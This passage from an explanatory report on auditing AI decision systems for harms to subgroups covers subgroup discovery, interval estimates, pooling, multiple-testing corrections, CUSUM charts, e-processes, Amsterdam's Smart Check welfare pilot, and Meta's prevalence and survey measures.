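| Regular earnings, online | 85,500 | 1,620 | 1.9% |

The overall error rate is 2%. Broken down by earnings, it is 3.8% for all irregular earners, and broken down by channel, it is 2.9% for everyone who phones. For the 500 households in both groups, one payment in five is wrong, which neither breakdown shows. With only those breakdowns, the agency might have retrained its AI on irregular earnings in general, when the fault lay in how call-centre notes reached the system.

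Crossing characteristics quickly produces more groups than anyone can check. Five characteristics with four categories each make 1,024 combinations. If staff recheck 2,000 payments a month, that is about two per combination. It makes more sense to cross a few characteristics with a plausible reason to expect trouble, and leave the wider search to software.

### Searching for groups nobody named

Subgroup discovery software groups similar cases, so analysts can look for high error rates without specifying the groups first. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues tested a simplified version of one such method, DOMINO, on an AI that looks for enlarged hearts in chest X-rays.

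1. A separate, general-purpose image model turns each X-ray into a list of numbers describing what it looks like. A standard statistical technique shortens the list.
2. The analyst adds the heart model's own prediction for that X-ray.
3. A clustering program sorts the X-rays into a chosen number of groups, so that members of a group look alike and get similar predictions.
4. The analyst uses these groups to sort a fresh set of X-rays, and compares the heart model's error rates between groups.
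5. Finally, the analyst checks which known characteristics, such as age or the angle of the X-ray, are unusually common in each group.

In the third step, the program scores how well an X-ray fits a group:

fit = group's share of cases × match on appearance × (match on prediction)^γ

The program adjusts the groups to get the best overall fit it can across all the X-rays. The analyst chooses γ. When γ is 0, only appearance counts, and higher values give more weight to the prediction.

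The original DOMINO also used the correct diagnosis to form groups. Bissoto and colleagues left it out, so the method can sort new patients before anyone knows their diagnosis. Measuring the errors in the fourth step still requires correct answers, which the payments agency would get from random rechecks. Instead of an X-ray, the agency would use a household's record, with details such as the number of employers and how often earnings change.

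The researchers trained the heart model on 80% of 223,228 X-rays, formed 15 groups using another 10%, and measured errors on the remaining 22,281.

| | Groups defined by known characteristics | Groups found by the software |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 to 0.94 | 0.61 to 0.92 |
| Share of enlarged hearts detected | 0.39 to 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.98 |

One discovered group consisted largely of men with a high body mass index. The model's accuracy for them was 0.89, slightly above its average of 0.87, but it detected only about one enlarged heart in ten. Most people in the group had normal hearts, so a model that nearly always predicted "normal" was usually right. An oversight body that compared groups only by accuracy would have ranked these patients among the better served.

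Some of the extra spread comes from the method, which groups X-rays partly by the model's predictions and so tends to put positive predictions together. In a group where every prediction is positive, the model detects every enlarged heart and wrongly flags every normal one, whatever the patients have in common. The group with the worst accuracy was close to this, with 98% of enlarged hearts detected and only 2% of normal hearts correctly cleared. Only that group differed significantly from the rest in area under the curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold for a positive prediction.

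The method does seem able to find real groups, though. In a test with a known answer, the researchers added fake vertical lines and a fake hospital tag to some X-rays so that the model would learn to rely on them. The software separated all four combinations of line and tag. An analyst who knew about only one mark would have missed the largest gaps, for the same reason that the payments agency has to group people by earnings and phone reporting together.

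In the real X-rays, the groups were related more to the angle of the image and devices such as tubes than to demographics. Some had no explanation in the records, even though these X-rays are unusually well documented. When the researchers replaced the general image model with a medical one, the gaps were about as large but the groups changed. A group of older patients appeared, and the link with body mass index disappeared. An oversight body should therefore treat a discovered group as a lead to investigate, and run the search in more than one way.

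The researchers also retrained the heart model to do better on a group that contained many patients with pacemakers. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on enlarged and normal hearts, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on X-rays with pacemakers. Only 200 X-rays had the labels needed for this comparison, so the true gain could easily be smaller. The researchers tested the method on only one condition and one collection of images, and not on anything like benefit payments.

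### One error in fifty cases

Suppose staff recheck 50 payments from a small group and find one error. The observed rate is 2%, the same as the overall index, but the true rate could be much higher. Bissoto and colleagues use Wilson's interval to express this kind of uncertainty:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.02 and n = 50, the interval runs from 0.4% to 10.5%. A simpler formula that many people learn first, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives −1.9% to 5.9%, which includes impossible negative rates and puts the upper end too low.

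Even with no errors in 50 cases, Wilson's interval goes up to 7%. With 10 errors in 500 cases, it narrows to between 1.1% and 3.6%. The most direct remedy is therefore to recheck more cases from the groups that matter. The agency could draw 500 of its 2,000 monthly rechecks from households with irregular earnings, instead of the 100 or so expected from a random sample. It would then have to weight those households at 5%, their share of the caseload, when calculating the overall rate.

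Some groups will still be too small, and for these a common remedy is partial pooling, which combines a group's own rate with the overall rate. In *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) describe it as a compromise between treating all groups as the same and analysing each one entirely on its own. A simple version for error rates is:

pooled rate = (errors found + k × overall rate) ÷ (cases checked + k)

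This works as if the analyst had added k imaginary cases with the average error rate to every group. The value of k comes from how much the groups' rates differ beyond what chance would produce. If they differ a lot, k is small and each group mostly keeps its own rate. With an overall rate of 2% and k = 100, which would suit groups whose true rates typically differ from the average by about 1.4 percentage points, the results are:

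| Errors found | Cases checked | Observed rate | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 50 | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 50 | 8% | 4% |
| 40 | 500 | 8% | 7% |

Pooling halves the estimated error rate for a group with four errors in 50, because that many could well be bad luck. It barely changes the estimate for a group with 40 errors in 500, which is much stronger evidence of a high rate. Ranking groups by their pooled rates therefore makes tiny groups less likely to top the list just because of their size.

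But pooling also makes a small group that really is badly treated look more like everyone else. If the true rate in the third row is 8%, the pooled figure understates it by half. Bi and colleagues warn that too much pooling biases the result, and that borrowing data from unsuitable sources can make estimates worse. An estimate for seasonal fruit pickers should probably borrow from data on other seasonal workers rather than on salaried families. The agency should also print the raw count and the interval beside the pooled rate, and never conclude from a pooled rate alone that a small group is doing fine.

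### When nobody recorded who belongs to the group

Often the agency can't calculate a group's rate because it never asked who belongs to the group. This is common in medical AI. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI devices approved in the United States, which found that fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity, fewer than 1% with socioeconomic information, and fewer than 19% with results by age.

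It is better to report people who leave a question blank as a separate group, though analysts tend to drop them. Suppose 30% of households leave the ethnicity question blank, and 4% of their payments are wrong. If the overall error rate is 2%, the rate among households that answered is only 1.1%, and an analysis restricted to them would leave out most of the errors.

Another option is to guess membership from a proxy, such as surname and postcode. Wrong guesses usually make the gap between groups look smaller. Suppose 10,000 households belong to a minority with an error rate of 6%, while the other 90,000 have a rate of 1.6%. The proxy puts 10,000 households in the minority, but only 6,000 of them belong there. If, within each real group, errors are equally common whether or not the proxy puts a household in the minority, the households it puts there will have an error rate of 4.2%, and the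 apparent gap will be little more than half the real one.

A proxy can also exaggerate a gap or show one that doesn't exist. If the office serving a minority neighbourhood is badly run, a proxy based on postcodes will count errors suffered by everyone in the neighbourhood as errors suffered by the minority, which is another example of the ecological fallacy.

Asking people directly is usually better. The agency could invite a random sample of a few thousand households to answer voluntary questions about ethnicity, disability and language. A separate body would link the answers to payment records and keep them from the AI and the staff who decide claims. People who distrust the agency may be less likely to reply, so answers would still be missing, but the agency can compare error rates between those who replied and those who didn't. Subgroup discovery can also find a badly served group without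 any demographic data, although the agency wouldn't know whether its members share a protected trait.

### Small numbers and privacy

Because small counts can identify people, agencies often hide any that fall below a minimum, such as 10. Hiding one number may not be enough. If an office publishes a total of 60 wrong payments, of which 41 went to families with children and 16 to pensioners, anyone can work out that the hidden figure for the only other group is 3. To prevent this, the office has to hide a second group's figure or leave out the total.

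The groups hidden this way are the smallest, and any error rate among them is consistent with the overall average. A public dashboard could therefore follow every privacy rule and still leave out the people the system serves worst. The agency should at least state how many groups it has hidden and how many households they contain.

Combining twelve months of data often lifts a group above the minimum, but it delays the warning. Merging groups also works if they are alike. If the agency merges 40 households with an error rate of 20% and 400 with a rate of 2%, the published figure is 3.6% and the problem is hard to see. Some agencies instead add random noise to every count, but noise of about five either way makes a count of 3 useless, though it hardly matters for a count of 600.

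These rules apply to published figures, so the oversight body can still examine the full figures under a duty of confidentiality and then report in words that a small group has a serious problem. This seems the best arrangement for very small groups, though it requires the public to trust a finding they can't check.

### Groups that look bad by chance

False alarms are already likely with 20 groups, and there are more of them when software searches hundreds. Suppose the true error rate is 2% for everybody, and staff check 50 cases in each of 1,000 groups. About 18 groups will have four or more errors, an observed rate of at least 8%. A report that listed only those 18 would look alarming, even though their true error rate is the same as everyone else's.

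Subgroup discovery is especially prone to false positives. As Bi and colleagues explain, a clustering program will divide cases into groups even when no real groups exist. If an analyst then uses the same data to test whether the groups differ, ordinary statistical tests will show significant differences too often, because the program formed the groups to be different.

The best protection against mistaking luck for a real problem is fresh data. The agency can search for groups in January's rechecks, write down exactly who belongs to each one, and test those groups in February's. A group that had four errors in 50 by luck should have about one in 50 in February, while a group with a real problem should have a high error rate again. Bissoto and colleagues did something similar by forming their groups on one set of X-rays and measuring errors on another. This test is harder with rare groups,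 which may have hardly any members in the second sample.

Analysts should also adjust for the number of groups they test. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were really none. Suppose tests on five groups give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.2 and 0.6. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual cut-off of 0.05 by the number of tests, giving 0.01, so only the group with 0.001 passes. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm to at most 5%.

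The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 in turn. The largest p-value below its cut-off is 0.025, so the method flags that group and the two with smaller p-values. It is designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the groups it flags, on average. This makes it a sensible way to choose which groups staff should look into, since a false alarm takes up only some of their time. Bonferroni is safer when a finding could lead to a fine or to switching the system off.

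Both corrections make it easier to miss a real problem, particularly in a small group. An oversight body with good reason to worry about ten groups therefore shouldn't correct across a thousand. It can test those ten separately, with their own correction, and treat tests of the rest as exploratory. Neither calculation accounts for repeating the tests every month, which gives each group another chance of a false alarm.

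## Detecting divergence while the system runs

An agency can't safely rely on a single check at launch, even though testing every month produces more false alarms. Claimants, the economy and the AI itself all change, and the groups treated worst can change with them. This seems to have happened in Amsterdam, where a welfare algorithm did well in its main bias test but wrongly flagged different people in live use.

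### Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to pick out welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can ask for bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, so a mistaken flag harms the applicant even if they eventually get the benefit. For Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, journalists analysed the model's code and had the city run tests on real applications. The model scored each application on 15 facts, excluding gender and nationality, and flagged any that scored above 0.56.

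The city judged fairness by the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. It could have chosen other measures, and for the first version of the model, which group appears to have fared worse depends on the measure used.

| First version of the model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
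| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, while Dutch applicants did worse on the last. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, narrowing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. An oversight body should therefore choose its measure before launch and keep it, because switching measures later could look like a change in the system.

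Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff re-investigated those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city then retrained it on reweighted data. The new weights gave Western nationals more influence and non-Western nationals less among past applications that had deserved investigation, and did the reverse among the rest.

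That nearly closed the gap. The city stated in its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, and promised close monitoring. The live pilot followed in the spring and summer of 2023.

| | Nationality | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the model | Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more | Wrongly flagged women more |
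| First model, past applications | Non-Dutch 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged | Men 14% more likely |
| Reweighted model, past applications | About equal | No improvement for men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch more likely | Women 22% more likely |

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, but was no better at finding the applications that needed investigating. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023.

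The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports more favourable results. The model appeared to perform better than the old method and made fewer false accusations, though the bias analysis was inconclusive. The sources also disagree about whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications in parallel. Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the caseworkers. If so, the city had no current comparison and couldn't tell how much of the change came from the applicants and how much from the model.

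"Inconclusive" may be a fair description, depending on how often the model wrongly flags people. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, the gap would be 1.4 times its standard error, which is not unusual by chance. If it wrongly flagged 30% of men and 36.6% of women, the gap would be 2.8 times its standard error, which chance rarely produces.

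Nobody has fully explained why the bias changed direction. More than half of the past cases used to train the model had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. That mismatch probably explains why the model flagged too many people, and a higher cut-off would have helped with that, but it doesn't explain the change in bias.

*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment system using five years of real decisions, says there is still little evidence on how public-sector AI behaves once it is in use. Amsterdam did evaluate its pilot, but the final evaluation came at the end of 2023, after the pilot was over. A permanent system needs a check that can raise an alarm while the system is still making decisions.

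### Fifty rechecks a month

Suppose the payments agency can recheck a random 1,000 payments each month, about 50 of which go to households with irregular earnings. If the group's error rate is 2%, staff should find about one error among the 50. If four or more errors trigger an alarm, the chance of a false alarm is about 1.8% a month. If the error rate rises to 12%, the chance of an alarm is about 87% a month.

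In the full sample of 1,000, the same rise would add only about five errors to the usual 20, which could easily be chance.

A risk of 1.8% a month adds up to about 19% over a year, and that is for one group. With 40 groups of this size, the agency should expect about 0.7 false alarms a month, or eight or nine a year. (The groups overlap, since every household has a local office, a type of benefit and a family size, which is how 40 groups of 50 fit into 1,000 rechecks.)

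Smaller problems are also easy to miss. If the error rate among irregular earners triples to 6%, the chance of four or more errors in a given month is only 35%.

Oversampling irregular earners makes a rise in their error rate much easier to detect. Suppose the agency draws 250 of its 1,000 rechecks from this group. At a 2% error rate it would expect five errors, and setting the alarm at 11 gives a 1.3% chance of a false alarm. The chance of catching a 6% rate within the month rises from 35% to 89%, and a 12% rate would almost certainly set off the alarm. The margin of error on the overall rate grows only from about 0.9 to 1.0 percentage points. But the agency can oversample a few groups at most, so it has to decide which ones it worries about most.

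### Cumulative-sum charts

A simple monthly rule ignores everything that happened in earlier months. Three errors in 50 isn't remarkable once, but it is if it keeps happening. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running score instead:

score = the larger of 0 and (last month's score + errors found − 2)

The 2 is halfway between the one error the agency expects at a 2% rate and the three it expects at 6%. In a normal month the score falls, but never below zero, so a good year can't hide a later problem. If the error rate rises to 6%, the score climbs by about one a month. In this example, the agency raises an alarm when the score reaches 4.

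| Month | Errors in 50 rechecks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 (alarm) |

No month had more than three errors, so the four-error rule would never have raised an alarm. But from month 2 to month 6, staff found 14 errors in 250 rechecks, a rate of 5.6%.

Any rule has to trade delay against false alarms. For irregular earners, each month at an error rate of 6% instead of 2% adds 200 wrong payments, and each month at 12% instead of 2% adds 500. The table compares the chart with three simple rules, using 50 rechecks per group.

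| Alarm rule | False alarms a year, 40 groups | Average months to detect 6% | Extra wrong payments by then | Average months to detect 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more errors in a month | 8.5 | 2.8 | 570 | 1.2 |
| 5 or more | 1.5 | 5.6 | 1,100 | 1.4 |
| 6 or more | 0.2 | 12.9 | 2,600 | 1.8 |
| CUSUM score of 4 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 870 | 1.5 |

Compared with the five-error rule, the chart produces half as many false alarms and detects a 6% rate more than a month sooner. It is slightly slower to detect a sudden jump to 12%, though six errors in one month always trigger it. The four-error rule is the fastest, and an agency with enough staff to investigate its eight or nine false alarms a year might reasonably prefer it.

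### Tests that stay valid however often someone looks

Even a good chart will eventually raise a false alarm. This is tolerable when an alarm only prompts someone to check the files, but less so when it could lead to a fine. Ordinary p-values don't solve this, because someone who keeps checking a p-value as data come in will eventually get a "significant" result even when nothing is wrong. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) instead uses e-processes, which work like a series of bets.

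Imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets against the claim that no more than 2% of payments to irregular earners are wrong. After each recheck, the stake is multiplied by

probability of that result if the rate is 6% ÷ probability of that result if the rate is 2%

An error multiplies the stake by 0.06 ÷ 0.02, or 3. A correct payment multiplies it by 0.94 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.96. After many rechecks:

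E = 3^(errors) × 0.96^(correct payments)

If the true rate is 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × (0.94 ÷ 0.98), which is exactly 1. The game is fair, so the gambler can't expect to get rich from it. If the rate is below 2%, the gambler loses on average. A result called Ville's inequality then gives the guarantee:

chance that E ever reaches 1 ÷ α is at most α

With α at 5%, the agency raises an alarm when £1 has become £20. Staff can look at the running total after each recheck, stop early or carry on for years, and the chance of a false alarm for that group is never more than 5%.

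One error in 50 rechecks turns the gambler's £1 into 39p. Four errors turn it into about £12, which is too little to raise the alarm, but five raise the alarm by turning it into about £37. If the error rate has been 6% from the start, the alarm comes after 112 to 153 rechecks on average, or two to three months.

If the group does well for a year first, the stake typically shrinks to about £0.00001. If the rate then rises to 6%, the gambler needs around 11 months to win back the losses and reach £20. Zhou and colleagues deal with late changes by splitting the stake. For example, the gambler could put 1/24 of the £1 on a problem starting in each of the next 24 months. The part placed on the right month has to grow 480-fold to reach £20, which takes about five months.

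For 40 groups, the agency can apply the Bonferroni correction again by raising the threshold from £20 to £800. The chance of any false alarm, in any group at any time, is then at most 5%. With the split stake and the higher threshold, detecting a 6% rate would take seven or eight months. The CUSUM chart takes a little over four, but across 40 groups it would probably raise one or two false alarms over the same two years. Oversampling helps here too, as 250 rechecks a month from irregular earners would cut the wait to less than two months.

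A sensible arrangement is to use the chart for routine monitoring and the e-process for findings that someone is going to contest.

### Trials of subgroup monitoring

Zhou and colleagues mainly asked whether an auditor can choose each case based on the last one and still draw valid conclusions. In one experiment, they gave a simulated AI a weakness in chemistry questions. An auditor who already knew about it could prove it with as few as 15 to 25 answers. This is similar to the household example, where a test designed to look for a 12% error rate needs 25 to 40 rechecks on average.

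An auditor who didn't know where the AI's weakness was needed more cases than one who did, because the first had to learn where to look. That auditor still did much better than one who followed a fixed plan. Fixed plans often missed the weakness, so the AI passed the audit. A pass therefore means only that this particular auditor found nothing.

The researchers also tested a system that uses a language model to extract facts such as housing problems from 81 clinical notes. Its agreement with human readers was 88% overall but ranged from 58% to 100% depending on the type of fact. The adaptive auditor soon concentrated on the types with low agreement, without any advance information about which they were.

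Other methods watch every group at once. DriftInspector, which Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024) describe in *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts*, lists all combinations of recorded characteristics above a minimum size, then compares each one's accuracy in a recent period with its accuracy in an earlier one:

t = difference in accuracy ÷ √(variance of the earlier estimate + variance of the recent one)

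DriftInspector raises an alarm if t is above 5 for any group. This very high threshold makes sense because one of the test datasets, a set of American census records, has 192,099 overlapping groups. The researchers changed the correct answers for some members of one group and checked whether each method detected the change. DriftInspector missed about 15% of these changes and had a false-alarm rate of 1.6%. Six methods that track only overall accuracy missed between 25% and 46%, though they did nearly as well as DriftInspector when the affected group made up 10% or more of the data.

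These changes were artificial, though, and often large. Suppose the payments agency has 500 earlier rechecks of irregular earners with 10 errors, and 50 new ones with 6. The formula gives a t of only about 2.4, below the threshold of 5, so the agency would miss a rise in the error rate from 2% to 12%. It would need roughly 300 new rechecks from that group to pass the threshold.

In *An Efficient Framework for Monitoring Subgroup Performance of Machine Learning Systems*, Ha (2022) tried to reduce the amount of checking by letting a program choose which group to test next. On a similar census dataset, the program found the worst-served group after about 100 group tests, far fewer than random or exhaustive search needed. At 50 rechecks per test, 100 tests would still take 5,000 rechecks, or five months of the agency's budget.

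### Late answers and altered outcomes

All of these methods need to know which decisions were wrong, and that information often arrives late. DriftInspector assumes that correct answers keep coming in, which is realistic for online advertising but less so for benefits, where staff may have to wait months for an employer's records. A three-month wait adds three months to every delay in the table of alarm rules, which means another 1,500 wrong payments at a 12% error rate.

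Unfinished rechecks can also bias the results, because easy cases tend to finish first. Suppose staff start 50 rechecks in March and finish the 40 simple ones by April, finding one error. The other 10 take until June and contain five. April's chart would show an error rate of 2.5%, but the real rate for March is 12%. The agency should group results by the month of payment and hold back a month's figure until nearly all its rechecks are finished. It can also publish the number still open, since a growing backlog in one group is a reason to investigate.

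A harder problem arises when the AI's own decisions change the outcome. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians book follow-up appointments for patients with a high predicted risk. The appointments keep some of these patients out of hospital, so the model's warnings about them look like mistakes, and the model appears less accurate as its warnings prevent more readmissions.

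One solution is to randomise some of the treatment and weight the results. Suppose 100 high-risk patients each have an 80% chance of a follow-up appointment, and 20 end up without one. If 10 of those 20 return to hospital, each counts as five patients (1 ÷ 0.2), so about 50 of the 100 would have returned if none had been given follow-up. Hospitals that can't randomise have to estimate the chance of treatment from their records and assume that those records contain everything that influenced the clinicians' decisions.

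Feng and colleagues compared several CUSUM charts on simulated patients. A chart that ignored the feedback was the fastest to detect a decline when the model got worse for everyone, but one of the slowest in some other cases. Charts for named subgroups did better than the overall chart in some simulations and worse in others, depending on how widespread the problem was and whether it fell within a named group. Subgroup charts also need more data at the start to establish what is normal for each group.

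Among the charts that allowed for the feedback, the one that did best tested for overconfident predictions in any subgroup. But its alarms are harder to interpret, because the model may have got worse or may have been slightly wrong about a small group from the beginning.

Benefits agencies often find out whether a claim was correct only if they investigate it. If the AI stops flagging a certain kind of claim, staff stop checking those claims and no longer record the errors in them. Random rechecks avoid this problem, as long as the AI doesn't influence which cases staff pick.

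### Early-warning signals

A chart or an e-process can raise an alarm only after a group has started to do worse. Some scientists hope to get a warning sooner. They theorise that a system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small shocks, so its ups and downs get bigger (rising variance) and each month looks more like the last (rising autocorrelation).

A simple model of a household's income shows why the two go together:

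gap from normal next month = φ × gap this month + new shock

variance = variance of the shocks ÷ (1 − φ²)

Here φ is between 0 and 1 and equals the autocorrelation from one month to the next. With φ at 0.5, a £500 setback shrinks to about £60 after three months. With φ at 0.9, perhaps because the family has run out of savings and is paying off expensive debt, about £365 remains. The variance is then about four times as high as with φ at 0.5, although the shocks are no bigger.

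The best evidence comes from ecology. In an experiment published in 2011, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a lake over three years, using a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing. The theory fits markets less well. Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues reported in 2016 that variability rose before major stock-market crashes but autocorrelation did not, so the crashes probably didn't result from a slow loss of resilience.

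Looking back at famous collapses also makes the signals seem more reliable than they are. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed in 2012 that simulated systems that collapse purely by chance often show the same signals beforehand. To know the false-alarm rate, researchers need to count the systems that showed the signals and didn't collapse.

False alarms would be easy to produce in a benefits agency. If staff cut the rechecks for a group from 100 a month to 50, the variance of its measured error rate doubles. If the dashboard switches to a three-month rolling average, autocorrelation rises to about 0.67 even when the monthly figures are independent. Short records can also cause false alarms, because an autocorrelation estimated from 24 months has a standard error of nearly 0.2, so a rise from 0.3 to 0.5 could easily be noise.

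Adding households together weakens the signals further. Suppose all 100,000 households have φ at 0.5 and independent shocks of the same size, and then φ rises to 0.9 for the 5,000 with irregular earnings. The variance of those households' incomes quadruples, but the variance of total income rises by only 15% and its autocorrelation rises from 0.50 to 0.57, changes that nobody could detect in two years of monthly figures.

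Steering can remove the warning signals. When the AI suspended doubtful claims to hold errors at 2%, the index had no variance from January to April, just before it would have jumped. Anyone looking for early warnings should therefore track the suspensions and how long individual families in a panel take to recover from a bad month. Slower recovery matters whether or not a tipping point exists, because those families are already in trouble for longer.

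Even then, the theory applies only to problems that build up gradually. If a software update doubles a group's error rate overnight, there is no slowing down beforehand to measure.

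## Evidence gathered outside the system

A chart of recheck results can show problems only in cases that someone rechecks, and staff usually pick those cases from the operator's own records. Some of the people a system harms are missing from those records, and others have records that show no sign of harm.

The payments agency's 2% error rate leaves out people who give up on a claim and people who are paid correctly but still run out of money. A fruit picker might abandon the online form at the page that requires twelve months of payslips, and because no claim exists, the log contains no wrong decision. Another household has its claim suspended, sends in documents twice, hears nothing and stops trying, and the log records the claim as withdrawn. A family whose payments follow last month's earnings, as the rules require, may run out of money every other month while the log correctly marks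 all twelve payments as right.

Four kinds of evidence can fill some of these gaps, and each has gaps of its own.

| Source | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random rechecks | Errors that nobody noticed or complained about | People missing from the list that staff sample, and harm that the rules allow |
| Complaints and appeals | Problems that nobody thought to measure | People who don't know they can complain, or don't think it's worth it |
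| Surveys of affected people | Harm that people never reported | People who don't answer, and events they forget or misdate |
| Linked records from other institutions | What happened later, even to people who left | Harm that no institution recorded, and people whose records don't match |

### Random rechecks

Britain's official sampling of benefit claims for errors is a good model for a random recheck. The Department for Work and Pensions draws claims at random, and trained reviewers check each claimant's circumstances afresh instead of relying on the file. Because the selection is random, the result doesn't depend on who complains or which claims a computer flags.

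An agency that copies this should hide the AI's decision until the reviewer has made their own. A reviewer who already knows the AI paid £612 may well look for reasons why £612 is right.

The list that staff sample from matters as much as the checking. In April of the spring example, the AI paid 97,000 households and suspended 3,000 that were owed money. A random sample of 2,000 payments would contain about 40 errors, or 2%. A sample of 2,000 from all 100,000 households due a decision would contain about 39 wrong payments and 60 wrongly suspended households, an error rate of nearly 5%. The list should also include recent refusals and closed claims, but it would still leave out the fruit picker who never finished the form.

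The results of rechecks also depend on what counts as an error. Britain's headline figures, for example, leave out money that claimants miss out on through their own mistakes. And an agency that rechecks its own work can repeat its misreading of the rules, so an independent body should redo part of the sample.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, similarly samples the content it has acted against and estimates how much of it really broke the rules. In the first half of 2026 this "precision" averaged around 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), so about 8% of those actions were mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram in late 2025. The periods differ, but the second figure is much smaller mainly because it is a share of everything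 people posted rather than of the content Meta acted against.

Neither figure covers harmful content that stayed up, because the sample contains only content that Meta acted against.

### Instagram's two measures of harm

For harmful content that people actually see, Meta publishes a different number:

prevalence = views of content that breaks the rules ÷ all views of content

Meta's *Prevalence* explains that staff estimate prevalence by labelling a sample of views. In the last quarter of 2025, adult nudity and sexual activity made up an estimated 0.09–0.11% of views on Instagram. Facebook (2019) compared the measure to the concentration of a pollutant in the air, and Meta's *Q3 2022 Integrity and Safety Reports* (2022) recommended it as the best answer to "How safe is the platform?"

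In the summer of 2021, Meta also surveyed Instagram users about bad experiences on the platform. Arturo Bejar, an engineer who had run user protection at Facebook, pushed for the survey after returning as a consultant in 2019. Tsuji (2025), in *Meta’s highest executives neglected to help prevent sexual harassment of children*, reports that it gathered 270,000 responses, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids* puts the number of users surveyed at almost 240,000. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 13% had received an unwanted sexual advance in the previous seven days, according to Tsuji, and 19% had seen nudity or sexual images they didn't want to see, according to Reuters' *Meta survey found 19% of young teen Instagram users saw unwanted nude* (2026).

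A prevalence of 0.1% and a survey result of 19% look contradictory, but both could be right even if they covered the same year. Prevalence is a share of views, while the survey gives a share of people over a week, and people see a lot of posts in a week. If violating views fall at random:

share of people who see at least one = 1 − (1 − prevalence)^(views per person)

For a teenager who views 1,000 posts a week (an invented figure), a prevalence of 0.1% means one violating view a week on average, and a 63% chance of at least one if these views fall at random. In practice they don't, because the algorithm shows different people different things. A thousand such teenagers would have 1,000 violating views a week between them. Those views could all go to one person or be spread evenly, one each, so prevalence alone can't show whether 0.1% of the teenagers saw any, or 100%, or some share in between.

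The two measures also define harm differently. Prevalence counts content that breaks Meta's rules, but the survey covered images that people "didn't want to see", which could include many that the rules allow. Meta's figure also leaves out private conversations on Instagram Direct. Yet in an internal slide deck by Meta (2024), which became a court exhibit, 68.6% of the people who reported a recent unwanted sexual advance said it came through direct messages or chat.

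Counting views would understate this harm even if Meta did sample private messages. Meta states that the metric assumes harm is proportional to the number of views. An adult's message to one 14-year-old would count as one view, as would a glimpse of a nude photo while scrolling.

### How far to trust the survey

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a March 2025 deposition that became public in February 2026, Reuters reports. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the 19% figure for young teens in a Meta survey came from asking users about their experiences, not from reviewing posts, according to The Bridge Chronicle's *Meta Survey Finds 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Receiving Unwanted*.

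Survey answers can be inaccurate, because people may remember something from three weeks ago as happening this week, and two teenagers may have different ideas of what counts as a sexual advance. But these errors would have to be very large to make the result harmless. Even if half of the teenagers who reported an advance had misdated or misunderstood it, 6.5% of young teenagers would still have received one in a single week.

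The data were self-reported, but the survey was fairly well designed. Meta asked each user in a random sample about five issues, drawn at random from a list of 22. Users could answer that they had experienced the issue in the last seven days, longer ago, or not at all. Those who reported any recent experiences were asked where one of them happened, how it felt and what they did next.

The survey asked for people's age last, so Meta knows it for only 67.5% of respondents. If the same share of young teenagers dropped out before that question, and none of the dropouts had received an advance, the true rate would be about 9% instead of 13%. But 13% is more likely to be too low, because people who reported a bad experience had to get through follow-up questions before the age question and so had more chances to quit than people with nothing to report. Neither figure accounts for users who ignored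 the survey or had already left Instagram.

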